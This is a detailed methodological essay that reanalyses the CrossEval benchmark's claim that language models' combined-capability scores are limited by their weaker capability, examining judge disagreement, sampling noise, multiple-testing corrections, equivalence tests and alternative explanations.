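With GPT-4o as the judge, the models score about equally well on reasoning and coding. With Claude as the judge, both scores are higher, but coding rises nearly three times as much as reasoning. Coding is therefore the higher score for 14 of the 17 models, up from eight. The combined score rises almost exactly as much as the coding score, so it moves away from reasoning and toward coding.

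One would expect this if Claude grades code more generously than GPT-4o does, regardless of what the models learned in training. Of the 19 task types in the combination, 12 involve code and programming and the other seven involve mathematical calculation, so generous grading of code would raise most of the combined scores too. For Spanish and reasoning, all three averages rise by similar amounts (2.11 for Spanish, 2.27 for reasoning and 2.28 for the combination), so changing the judge hardly moves the combined score relative to the two capabilities.

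The averages can't show which judge is right about code. GPT-4o may be too harsh on it, or Claude too lenient.

### Labels that change with the judge

Zhong and colleagues used a single judge for all capabilities because Claude grades more generously than GPT-4o. Judges also differed in generosity in *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real workplace sessions. Less capable judges gave higher scores, so the appendix advises against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard. The capable judges still agreed on which systems were strong and which were weak, and disagreed mostly about the middle of the ranking.

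Using one judge throughout only partly solves the problem, because the difference between the judges depends on the capability. For coding and reasoning, that difference changes the average gap by about four points, which is more than the threshold.

It is also easy to miss whether a judge scores higher or lower than human graders on average. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' scores correlated similarly with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their severity differed by as much as 219 points. Upgrading a judge within one model family could shift the scores by up to 133 points. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) also compared successive versions of judges and concluded that the upgrades were not interchangeable. Of the adjacent steps they tested,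 only the one from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the next size up gave a robust improvement.

CrossEval's threshold prevents some disagreements between the judges. Without a threshold, the two judges disagree about which capability is weaker in 18 of the 81 pairs. With a three-point threshold, 39 pairs have a label under both judges, and the judges disagree on only one of them. This is probably the best argument for having a threshold, though it doesn't show that three points is the right one.

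The one reversal is Llama 3.1 70B on long context and coding. GPT-4o gave it 68.82 on long context and 65.47 on coding, so coding was weaker by 3.35 points. Claude gave it 67.59 and 71.66, so long context was weaker by 4.07. The combined score is far below both capability scores under either judge, so the pair is in the same column of both tables. But a developer who followed the advice to improve the weakest capability would work on coding if they used GPT-4o's scores and on long context if they used Claude's.

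The 39 pairs also leave out the labels that disappear when the judge changes:

| | Claude gives a label | Claude gives no label |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o gives a label** | 39 | 19 |
| **GPT-4o gives no label** | 9 | 14 |

Of the 58 labels under GPT-4o, 38 also appear under Claude, with the same capability as the weaker one. In nine of the other 20, the order of the two scores reverses under Claude, but only Llama 3.1 70B's gap is large enough for the opposite label. Some of these nine gaps were large under GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7.55 points higher on Spanish than on image recognition, but when Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded its own answers, image recognition scored 1.67 points higher. Self-grading may have affected that case, but it can't explain the reversal for Llama 3.1 8B, whose coding score was 4.45 points below its long-context score under GPT-4o and 1.73 points above it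 under Claude.

The outcomes are more stable than the labels. Among the 39 pairs that both judges label, 35 have the same outcome, either below both capabilities or nearer the weaker one. Three of the four that change are for coding and reasoning. The fourth is o1-mini on long context and coding, which moves from just below both capabilities to 0.09 points above the weaker one. The two judges give the same outcome for 35 of the 36 pairs outside coding and reasoning, so "evaluator-agnostic" is a fair description of the other six combinations, as far as two judges can show.

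### Repeating a judge and calibrating it

Even an unchanged judge doesn't always give the same verdicts. Zhong and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero and fixed its random seed so that the scoring would be deterministic. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found that a temperature of zero was not enough for a related OpenAI model, GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 judged the same pairs of answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts several times, with the same instructions. The overall score moved by only about a point between runs, but the outcome (a win for one model, a win for the other, or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts.

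Reruns changed the outcome most often in close calls, with a rate of 43.4% when the judge had rated the two answers as tied and about 5% at the two largest margins. CrossEval's labels should be steadier than verdicts on single prompts because each score averages 100 ratings, but labels near the cutoff can also change easily. A one-point shift could remove the label from any pair with a gap between three and four, a range that includes 11 of the 58 labeled pairs.

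Yorke also reports that replacing GPT-4.1 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge moved the overall average score by 0.18 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of the prompts. Yorke recommends choosing a few plausible judge setups in advance, running each twice without changes, and reporting both the shift in the score and the share of individual outcomes that change. For CrossEval, the equivalent would be to report how many labels change between two runs of GPT-4o and how many change between GPT-4o and Claude. The first number would show how much of the disagreement between the judges is ordinary variation from run to run.

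Repeating the grading would not settle which judge is right about code, though. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated grades makes a judge's score more stable but not more accurate, and Yang and colleagues found that repeated samples from a judge add little when the samples' errors are correlated. Comparing the judge with people would help more. In Sunkavalli's tests, 30 to 100 essays with human scores were enough to correct most of the error that this kind of calibration can remove.

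CrossEval already has the data for this, because both the experts and the candidate judges rated its reference answers. Averaging the difference between each judge's ratings and the experts', separately for coding and reasoning, would show how much of the four-point disagreement comes from GPT-4o and how much from Claude.

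## How often chance produces a three-point gap on 100 prompts

Even a perfectly calibrated judge would give a model a somewhat different score on a different set of 100 prompts. How often this alone would push a gap past three points depends on s, the standard deviation of one model's ratings on one capability, in rating steps. One step equals 24.75 points and each score averages 100 ratings, so a score has a standard error of 24.75·s/√100, or 2.475·s points. The two capabilities have separate prompts, so the gap has a standard error √2 times as large, or 3.5·s points.

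Zhong and colleagues print averages without standard deviations, so s has to be assumed, but the averages limit its range. If the judge gives whole-number ratings that average 3.6, s is smallest when every rating is a 3 or a 4 (0.49) and largest when every rating is a 1 or a 5 (1.91). Neither extreme is likely. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.88 for subjective ratings on a five-point scale. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports 13 to 15 points on a 100-point scale, equivalent to 0.5 or 0.6 of a CrossEval step.

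Three values around 1 give these results:

| | s = 0.8 | s = 1.0 | s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a score | 1.98 | 2.48 | 2.97 |
| Standard error of a gap | 2.80 | 3.50 | 4.20 |
| Chance that two equal capabilities differ by more than three points | 28% | 39% | 48% |
| Gap needed to pass a 95% test | 5.5 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| CrossEval pairs that pass | 31 | 21 | 15 |
| Of these, below both capabilities | 16 | 9 | 5 |
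| Of these, between and nearer the weaker | 15 | 12 | 10 |

If the ratings were as close together as the translation ratings, with s at 0.6, the three-point rule would still give two equal capabilities a label about 15% of the time. The smallest possible s for whole-number ratings that average 3.6 is 0.49, and the rate would then be about 8%, still above the 5% error rate of a conventional test.

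As NIST points out, standard errors calculated this way are too large for a claim about these exact prompts alone.

### Right labels, wrong labels and no labels

Two capabilities are rarely exactly equal, so it also matters how the rule handles true gaps of different sizes. With s = 1, the value behind all the figures from here on unless the text gives another, the rates are:

| True gap | Correct label | Reversed label | No label |
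|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| 3 points | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| 5 points | 72% | 1% | 27% |
| 10 points | 98% | Under 0.1% | 2% |

The rule seldom names the wrong capability when the true gap is three points or more, but it often labels smaller gaps too. A one-point gap gets a label 41% of the time, only slightly more often than no gap, and nearly a third of those labels name the wrong capability. The close agreement between GPT-4o and Claude on which capability is weaker cannot reveal this kind of error, because both judges used the same prompts.

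A gap must reach 6.9 points to pass a 95% test, which is more than twice the published threshold. Of the 21 pairs that pass, none compares coding with reasoning, where the largest gap is 6.31 points. The 17 gaps between coding and reasoning have a root-mean-square size of 3.4 points, and chance alone would produce about 3.5. Model families may still have real differences, since all four Claude models scored higher on coding and all three Reka models scored higher on reasoning. But for any single model, the gap is weak evidence that it is stronger at one than the other.

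### How many prompts it would take

With 100 prompts per capability, a test at the 95% confidence level would detect a true three-point gap about 14% of the time. A common measure of a test's sensitivity is the smallest true gap it would detect 80% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates this gap as 2.8 standard errors. For CrossEval, that is 9.8 points.

With about 520 prompts per capability, a measured gap of three points would be just significant. But if the true gap were three points, the measured gap would fall below three, and so miss significance, half the time. Detecting a true three-point gap 80% of the time takes about 1,070 prompts per capability. Miller's assumptions gave 1,450 because they included a wider spread of scores. If Zhong and colleagues had used 1,070 prompts in each of the 14 sets, with three reference answers per prompt and two experts per answer,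 they would have needed about 90,000 expert ratings instead of 8,400.

Having the model answer each prompt several times is cheaper, but it helps less. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If their scores are treated as independent, the difference must be about 11 points to be significant. Averaging many answers to each problem lowers that threshold to about 8 points, and also pairing the models' results problem by problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that in paired comparisons the variation between repeated answers is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions, so averaging and pairing work well together. An evaluator comparing coding with reasoning can average but can't pair, so the drop from 11 to 8 is a better guide to what repeated answers would achieve. Wang's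 data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the proportions could differ for ratings.

The usual formulas may also understate the uncertainty for sets this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against relying on them below a few hundred questions because the error bars are usually too narrow. The problem is probably milder for ratings that average near the middle of the scale than for pass/fail scores near 0 or 100%, but 6.9 points is still more likely to be too low than too high.

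### Errors that more prompts don't reduce

The calculation so far covers the choice of prompts and the random variation in answers and ratings, but not the choice of judge or the wording of the judge's instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates all of these together. Messing has several judges grade the same answers under several wordings, repeats the grading, and fits a statistical model that divides the variance among the sources.

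In one of Messing's examples, three judges scored 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' overall scoring levels accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. In Messing's safety and ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance.

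The choice of judge should affect CrossEval's gaps less than its individual scores, because a judge's overall generosity cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. But the gap between coding and reasoning still differs by four points depending on whether GPT-4o or Claude does the grading, and grading a thousand more prompts with GPT-4o would not reduce that difference.

Messing demonstrates the problem with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. The target was the average result over three judges and five wordings of the instructions. With 100 matches, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one wording contained the target about 95% of the time. With 2,000 matches, it contained the target only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around that one judge's average. A larger CrossEval would therefore need more judges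 as well as more prompts. In the safety example, Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports the opposite, that most of the noise comes from the model under test and little from the judge. The two results are compatible because that study uses the same judge before and after a change to a model, so the judge's constant biases cancel, whereas Messing counts disagreement between different judges as error.

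The same study includes a null test, which compares two independent samples from one unchanged model to measure how large a difference chance alone produces. Anyone with CrossEval's individual ratings could run a similar check by randomly splitting each set of 100 prompts in half and comparing the averages. Averages of 50 ratings vary more, so a three-point gap between full sets corresponds to a gap of about 4.2 points between halves. The share of splits with a gap above 4.2 points would estimate the rule's false-label rate without assuming a value for s.

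### Picking the lower of two scores

The label "weaker" goes to whichever capability scored lower, and a score is more likely to be the lower one if chance pulled it down. Messing uses the mirror image of this effect to study developers who test several versions of a model on a leaderboard and publish only the best result. The expected inflation is

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)]·σ,

where K is the number of versions, the Z's are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For K = 2, the expected maximum is 0.56. By symmetry, the lower of two equally noisy scores is too low by the same amount.

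If two capabilities were equal, CrossEval's standard error of 2.475 points would make the lower score 1.4 points too low on average and the higher score 1.4 points too high. The average gap would therefore be 2.8 points, almost the whole three-point threshold. Among equal pairs that exceeded the threshold, the average gap would be 4.9 points, and the lower score would be about 2.5 points too low. The effect disappears when the true gap is large, because chance then hardly ever changes which score is lower.

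If a developer picked a labeled weakness of this kind, trained the model on it, and retested the model on fresh prompts, the score would rise by about 2.5 points on average even if the training had done nothing.

Selection biases the weakest-link finding in two opposite directions. The cross-capability score was not chosen for being high or low, so comparing it with a weaker score that is too low makes it look too good. This effect is smaller when the combination's prompts are Spanish translations of the weaker capability's prompts, because an unusually hard set would lower both scores. In some of the 21 pairs where the cross-capability score falls between the two individual scores, it might therefore fall below both if the weaker capability were measured without error. But the stronger score is too high, which exaggerates its distance from the cross-capability score.

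### Testing 81 gaps at once

If the two capabilities were equal in all 81 pairs, a 95% test would still find about four significant gaps, and the three-point rule would label about 32 pairs. CrossEval has 58 labeled pairs, which is more than chance would produce, but we can't tell from the total which labels are mistaken.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Dividing 5% by 81 gives about 0.06% for each pair, so a gap must be at least 3.42 standard errors from zero, or 12.0 points. This limits the chance of any false label among the 81 pairs to at most 5%.

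Holm's procedure, which Chandrahas used for the MMLU leaderboard, gives the same protection and is slightly less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/81, the second with 0.05/80 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives a looser guarantee, keeping the expected share of false labels among all the labels at or below 5%. That guarantee may hold only roughly for CrossEval, because one model's reasoning score appears in up to three of the pairs.

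| Rule | Gap needed | Labeled pairs | Below both capabilities | Between, nearer the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point rule | 3.0 | 58 | 37 | 21 |
| 95% test, uncorrected | 6.9 | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 9.1 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Holm | 11.8 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Bonferroni | 12.0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Under every rule, all the labeled pairs have cross-capability scores closer to the weaker capability's score than to the stronger one's. The share of pairs that score below both capabilities falls from 64% to 20% as the rules get stricter, mainly because the stricter rules keep different combinations. Of the ten pairs that pass the Bonferroni correction, five involve tool use and the other five are for Spanish and image recognition.

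The right correction depends on what the labels are for. Holm's procedure suits a published list of each model's weaker capabilities, where every entry should be reliable. For a summary of many models, where a few false labels do little harm, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is better because it discards less of the data.

### Stronger, equivalent or undecided

The three-point rule also treats all unlabeled pairs alike. Some of them may have capabilities that are close to equal, and others may have a substantial gap that 100 prompts were too few to reveal. An equivalence test can separate the two cases. The usual version, called two one-sided tests, starts from the assumption that the true gap is at least as large as some margin m and asks whether the data rule that out in both directions. In practice, the evaluator checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m.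 A three-way rule could work like this:

1. Before looking at the scores, choose m, the smallest gap that would matter to a user.
2. If the 90% interval lies within ±m, call the two capabilities equivalent.
3. If it doesn't, and the 95% interval excludes zero, call the higher-scoring capability stronger.
4. Otherwise, call the pair undecided.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because a gap can be real but negligible. In the audio study, the 90% interval for the difference between two systems ran from 0.002 to 0.229 rating steps, which excludes zero but lies within the study's margin of 0.25.

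Several recent studies give reasons for their margins. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses three points on a 100-point scale, the same number as CrossEval's threshold, because three points is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. In CrossEval, 0.2 standard deviations would be about five points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses five percentage points because the two groups of models it distinguishes are 30 to 48 points apart. Both studies also report results for other margins.

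A margin calculated from the data afterward supports the weaker claim that the data rule out effects at least that large. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls this margin an exclusion bound. For Llama 3.1 70B on coding and reasoning, the bound is 8.3 points, which is too wide to show that the two capabilities are about equal.

The audio study's margin of a quarter of a rating step converts to 6.2 CrossEval points. With that margin as an illustration, the three verdicts look like this:

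| Model and capabilities | Gap | 90% interval | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, Spanish minus image recognition | 16.95 | 11.2 to 22.7 | 10.1 to 23.8 | Spanish is stronger |
| Llama 3.1 405B, reasoning minus coding | 0.12 | −5.6 to 5.9 | −6.7 to 7.0 | Equivalent |
| Llama 3.1 70B, coding minus reasoning | 2.59 | −3.2 to 8.3 | −4.3 to 9.5 | Undecided |

Applied to all 81 pairs, without a correction for multiple tests, the rule gives:

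| Verdict | s = 0.8 | s = 1.0 | s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capability is stronger | 31 | 21 | 15 |
| Equivalent | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Undecided | 39 | 54 | 66 |

Of the 58 pairs that Zhong and colleagues labeled, 37 become undecided at s = 1, as do 17 of the 23 they left out. Seven pairs would meet a stricter rule that calls a capability stronger only if the whole 95% interval lies beyond the margin, so that the gap is both real and large enough to matter.

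With a three-point margin, no pair could be shown to be equivalent, because the 90% interval is about 11.5 points wide and the range from −3 to +3 is only six. If two capabilities are equal, an evaluator would need about 1,170 prompts per capability for an 80% chance of confirming that they are within three points of each other, or about 275 with the 6.2-point margin. Both figures rise if the true gap isn't zero. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which plans sample sizes for the same kind of test, notes that the number required grows without limit as the true gap approaches the margin.

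### The case for a fixed threshold

Any reader can apply a fixed threshold to the printed averages, and it requires no assumption about the spread of the ratings. The three-point rule always labels the same 58 pairs as having a stronger capability, whereas the three-way rule labels between 15 and 31, depending on s. But when every set has 100 prompts and the ratings are about equally spread, a 95% test is also a fixed threshold, of roughly seven points. If that threshold is stated clearly, readers can apply it as easily as the three-point one.

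A better defense is that Zhong and colleagues make a claim about models in general, which can hold even if individual labels are unreliable. If cross-capability scores simply varied around the midpoint of the two capabilities, chance would put about half of them on each side, but all 58 are on the weaker side. Even if many of the labels are wrong, noise seems unlikely to produce such a one-sided result.

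The 58 pairs are not 58 independent pieces of evidence, though, because all the models answered the same prompts. If the 100 prompts for long context and coding happened to be unusually hard, all 17 scores would drop together. A safer check treats each combination as one observation and uses no labels at all. It compares the models' average cross-capability score with the average midpoint of their two capability scores:

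| Combination | Average midpoint | Average cross-capability score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and reasoning | 66.50 | 65.35 | −1.1 |
| Image recognition and reasoning | 63.29 | 56.02 | −7.3 |
| Long context and coding | 67.80 | 56.91 | −10.9 |
| Spanish and reasoning | 68.80 | 65.01 | −3.8 |
| Spanish and image recognition | 66.29 | 60.68 | −5.6 |
| Tool use and coding | 54.46 | 49.80 | −4.7 |
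| Tool use and reasoning | 53.87 | 48.34 | −5.5 |

All seven differences are negative, and they average −5.6 points. In the worst case, the noise in each set of prompts would affect every model equally, so averaging over models would not reduce it. Even then, the standard error of the average difference would be at most about 1.4 points, which puts the average nearly four standard errors from zero, if not more. In the same worst case, the individual differences for image recognition with reasoning and for long context with coding would be statistically significant at the 95% level. The difference for Spanish with image recognition might be too, because the Spanish prompts are translations of the image prompts and some of the noise would cancel.

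So chance in the choice of prompts does not plausibly explain the overall shortfall. But the comparison does not identify the cause, since uniformly harder prompts in the combined sets would have the same effect as a weakest link. It also does not help a developer decide which capability to improve in one model, because that decision depends on a single gap, with a standard error of about 3.5 points.

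## Other explanations for the weakest-link pattern

Unlimited testing would remove the noise from CrossEval's scores, but it wouldn't show why models do worse on combinations. The weaker capability may limit their performance, as Zhong and colleagues conclude. The combination prompts may also be harder, or needing two capabilities at once may lower scores by a few points regardless of which one is weaker.

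### Harder prompts

Zhong and colleagues report that models average 65.72 on single capabilities and 58.67 on combinations. The 65.72 matches the printed scores only if OpenAI's two o1 models are excluded. With all 17 models, the averages are 67.06 and 59.98. The single-capability average includes English, so it is closer to compare each combination with the midpoint of its two capabilities' scores. Combinations fall below that midpoint by an average of 5.6 points.

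Harder prompts could account for all of that shortfall, even though every set has the same mix of easy, medium and hard prompts. Zhong and colleagues' appendix lists each model's average score at each level. On average, models score 6.3 points higher on easy prompts than on medium ones, but only 0.5 points higher on medium prompts than on hard ones. Five of the 17 models, including all four Claude models, did slightly better on hard prompts than on medium ones. At those rates, models would score less than one point lower on a set of only hard prompts than on the standard mix. Two sets can therefore have the same mix of labels and still differ in difficulty by several points.

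The largest shortfall is for long context with coding, where the combined tasks seem harder than the individual ones. The long-context tasks involve summarizing one or more documents or answering questions about them. The coding tasks involve writing, documenting, debugging or reviewing code. The combined tasks include generating and debugging code for a whole repository, which is hard even for human programmers who can read long documents and write good functions. Models may have trouble using the two capabilities together, or repository work may just be more demanding.

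A task can also become harder without requiring more of any one ability. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, call this amalgamation. Their example is an exercise of ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten answers are right. Each addition is as easy as it would be alone, but there are more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

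CrossEval's judge gives partial credit, so the effect should be weaker there. But an English or Spanish prompt can count as hard just because it makes five or more demands, so some of CrossEval's difficulty comes from the number of demands. If prompts that combine two capabilities tend to make more demands, models would lose points on them even if they were equally good at both capabilities.

### Two formulas that fit about equally well

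Suppose the cross-capability score equals the weaker score minus a fixed penalty. This is the weakest-link idea in its simplest form, and a penalty of 2.7 points fits the 81 pairs best. Now suppose instead that it equals the average of the two scores minus a fixed penalty. Here the best penalty is 5.6 points, and neither capability has a special role. A model with a weaker score of 60 would get these cross-capability scores:

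| Stronger score | Gap | Weaker score minus 2.7 | Average minus 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 57.3 (below both) | 56.4 (below both) |
| 68 | 8 | 57.3 (below both) | 58.4 (below both) |
| 72 | 12 | 57.3 (below both) | 60.4 (between, nearer the weaker) |
| 80 | 20 | 57.3 (below both) | 64.4 (between, nearer the weaker) |

The averaging formula produces both outcomes in CrossEval's headline count. The score is below both capabilities when the gap between them is less than twice the penalty, or 11.2 points, and between them when the gap is larger. It can never be nearer the stronger capability, because subtracting a penalty from the average always gives a score on the weaker side. Either formula would therefore produce the most striking feature of the count, that all 58 labeled scores are on the weaker side.

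The averaging formula, applied to the gaps in the 58 labeled pairs, puts 45 scores below both capabilities and 13 between them. The recount found 37 below both and 21 between. The weaker-score formula puts all 58 below both, so it can account for the 21 only if there is noise or the penalty varies.

Which capability is worth improving depends on which formula is right. If the combined score equals the weaker of the two scores, a point gained on the weaker capability adds a point to the combined score, and a point gained on the stronger one adds nothing. If the combined score is the average, a point gained on either capability adds half a point, so it makes sense to work on whichever is easier to improve.

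The fit varies a lot by combination. This table covers all 81 pairs, including those with gaps of three points or less:

| Combination | Average gap | Average distance from the weaker score | Distance given by the averaging formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and reasoning | 2.8 | +0.3 | −4.2 |
| Image recognition and reasoning | 4.6 | −5.0 | −3.3 |
| Long context and coding | 4.0 | −8.9 | −3.6 |
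| Spanish and reasoning | 4.9 | −1.3 | −3.2 |
| Spanish and image recognition | 9.9 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Tool use with coding or reasoning | 17.0 | +3.4 | +2.9 |

The weaker-score formula gives −2.7 in every row. The averaging formula does better in the two rows with the largest gaps, where the formulas differ most. But one of those rows is based on three Llama models, and the other uses translated prompts, which causes a separate problem. Both formulas are far off for coding with reasoning and for long context with coding.

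If each combination has its own penalty, to allow for prompts of different difficulty, both formulas improve and the difference between them almost disappears. The root-mean-square error is then 3.87 points for the weaker-score formula and 3.85 for the averaging formula.

### What a regression on the gap would show

A regression can test the formulas more directly. For each pair, take the distance from the weaker score to the cross-capability score and fit a straight line to it as a function of the gap:

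c − w = a + b(s − w),

where w, s and c are the weaker, stronger and cross-capability scores. The weaker-score formula implies a slope b of 0, because raising the stronger score changes nothing. The averaging formula implies a slope of 0.5. The intercept a absorbs the penalty, so the slope can distinguish the formulas even if the combined prompts are harder, provided the extra difficulty is about the same for every model.

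A single line through all 81 pairs has a slope of 0.40, close to the averaging formula's 0.5. But part of that slope comes from differences between combinations, such as the high position and large gaps of the tool-use pairs. With a separate intercept for each combination, the slope is 0.27, about halfway between the averaging formula's 0.5 and the weakest-link formula's 0. A rough 95% interval, treating the pairs as independent, runs from −0.03 to 0.57, so the published scores don't rule out either formula.

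The slopes within single combinations are also erratic. The slope is −0.7 for image recognition with reasoning and 1.4 for long context with coding. The three Reka models strongly influence both slopes. They did very badly on these two combinations, and they happen to have fairly large gaps in one and small gaps in the other.

Noise in the individual scores also biases the slope. If chance lowers the weaker score by two points, both the gap and the distance from the weaker score to the cross-capability score grow by two points. The two therefore tend to rise together even if the stronger capability has no effect. If chance raises the stronger score by two points, the gap grows but the distance stays the same. With equal noise in both scores, these effects average out to a slope of one half, which is also the slope the averaging formula gives.

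If noise accounts for a share λ of the variance in the measured gaps, the expected slope is approximately

(1 − λ)b + λ/2.

The approximation ignores cases in which noise changes which score is lower. If the weaker-score formula were true and half the variance were noise, the slope would be about 0.25, close to the measured 0.27. If the averaging formula were true, the slope would be 0.5 however much noise there was. The measured slope therefore supports the weaker-score formula somewhat more strongly than it appears to.

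How much better depends on λ, which can't be determined from the published averages. Noise biases the slope only if it affects models differently. An unusually hard set of prompts that lowers every model's score by the same amount, for example, shifts the line without changing its slope.

Anyone with the individual ratings could remove most of the bias by splitting the prompts in half. They would use one half to identify the weaker capability and measure the gap, and the other half to measure the gap again, along with the distance. The slope would then be the covariance of the first gap measurement with the distance, divided by the covariance of the two gap measurements. Because the halves contain different prompts, an unlucky draw in one would not affect the other.

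### The same question in educational testing

Designers of school tests have faced a version of this problem for decades. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate people's skills and the difficulty of questions from right and wrong answers. It has two main forms for questions that need several skills, and *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) defines and compares them.

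In a compensatory model, the chance of a correct answer depends on a weighted sum of the skills, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. In a non-compensatory model, the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances that each skill is sufficient, so one very weak skill limits the result however strong the others are. For example, a student needs to know about both fractions and equations to solve an equation containing fractions.

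Tamano and colleagues review earlier simulations in which researchers generated answers from a non-compensatory model, then fitted both compensatory and non-compensatory models to them. The two gave very similar results, especially when the skills were highly correlated. AI models that do well on one capability usually do well on others, so the two forms are also hard to tell apart in CrossEval. In the simulations, the forms differed most for people with one high skill and one low one, because the compensatory model substantially underestimated their higher skill. AI models with very uneven scores are therefore the most useful for telling the forms apart, but CrossEval has few of them.

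Answers to individual questions contain more information than averages. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted compensatory and non-compensatory statistical models to 11 language models' answers to 1,040 planning problems. Each language model was tested in up to three ways, such as with and without written reasoning. With two abilities each, the non-compensatory model predicted 86.1% of held-out results correctly and the compensatory model predicted 84.7%. The non-compensatory model also did better on two standard measures that penalize extra parameters.

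This is weaker evidence for a weakest link in planning than it looks, because Huang and colleagues tested a limited version of the compensatory model. Their version gives the two abilities equal weights in every problem, so only their sum matters and they act as a single ability. As expected, it predicted no better than a model with one ability, and both got 84.7% right. A fairer comparison would use a model that lets some problems depend more on one ability and others more on the other, like the compensatory model that Tamano and colleagues describe.

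### Trouble with combining

A model might also be good at two things separately but bad at doing them together. Improving the weaker capability might not remove this loss, because it comes from combining the two.

Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025) measured this loss in *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*. They turned written problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge into images and had seven models answer them in two ways. In the direct version, the model solved the problem from the image. In the two-step version, the same model first copied out the text and then, in a separate call, solved the problem from its copy. Both versions require reading and reasoning and use the same problems, so a difference between the scores can't come from one version having harder problems.

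All seven models averaged higher with two steps, by 0.39 to 22.19 points. Llama 3.2 11B scored 55.40% directly, 74.46% in two steps, and 76.98% when given a perfect copy of the text. Errors in reading therefore lowered its score by about 2.5 points, and failing to use the two skills together lowered it by about 19. The losses were smaller in model families whose training data included similar tasks. Some of the benefit of two steps may come from the explicit plan and extra room to work that two calls give a model.

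The method also works poorly when the model is weak at a single skill. On questions about counting objects in pictures, Molmo-7B scored 58.58% when it answered directly but only 24.60% in two steps. It was bad at counting items in a written list, which the two-step version required.

*STaD* (2026) gives models help with selected skills inside a longer task. In one comparison, models succeeded nearly twice as often with help on two skills as with help on only one of them. The paper attributes many failures to the interaction of skills rather than to any single weak skill. But the models got no help with the final step, so some of the remaining failures may come from that step.

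In CrossEval, harder prompts and trouble combining capabilities would both lower scores by an amount that varies between combinations. An evaluator would need something like the two-step test to tell them apart.

### Translated prompts

The two Spanish combinations have a different problem. Their prompts are translations of the reasoning and image prompts, while the prompts for Spanish alone are not translations and cover general requests such as factual questions, creative writing and advice.

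A model's score on Spanish with reasoning is its score on the reasoning test taken in Spanish. It should be close to the reasoning score simply because the questions are the same. Reasoning was weaker in all 13 labeled pairs for Spanish and reasoning, and image recognition was weaker in all 12 for Spanish and image recognition, so the translated prompts came from the weaker capability in all 25 labeled pairs involving Spanish. In these pairs, staying close to the weaker capability's score is therefore the same as staying close to the score on the original prompts.

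To separate the two, an evaluator would need models that are clearly worse at Spanish than at reasoning. The closest cases are o1-mini and o1-preview, which scored 1.93 and 2.66 points higher on reasoning than on Spanish. Their scores on reasoning in Spanish, 79.83 and 80.70, are slightly closer to their Spanish scores than to their reasoning scores. A weakest link would produce this pattern, but each score is within about a quarter of a point of the midpoint between the model's Spanish and reasoning scores. Changing the rating of one answer by one step would shift a score by roughly that much.

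Without the 25 Spanish pairs, the three-point rule leaves 33 labeled pairs. The score is below both capabilities in 22 of these pairs and between the two in 11. The pattern still holds, but with a little over half of the evidence.

The translations do help with the question of difficulty, because the tasks stayed the same. Zhong and colleagues point out that models still usually did worse on the translated prompts. Across the 29 Spanish pairs, labeled or not, the average loss was 1.2 points, and 19 pairs scored lower on the translation than on the original. This is a cleaner estimate of how much a second requirement lowers scores than the other combinations give. The loss is much smaller than the shortfalls for image recognition with reasoning and long context with coding, whose prompts were new. This is consistent with those prompts being harder, but coding with reasoning also had new prompts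 and shows no average shortfall from the weaker score.

### The prompting experiment

The best evidence for the weakest-link effect comes from an experiment in which Zhong and colleagues tried to change one capability at a time and measured how performance on the combinations changed. They gave each model the same tests before and after, so differences in difficulty between the prompt sets can't explain the changes.

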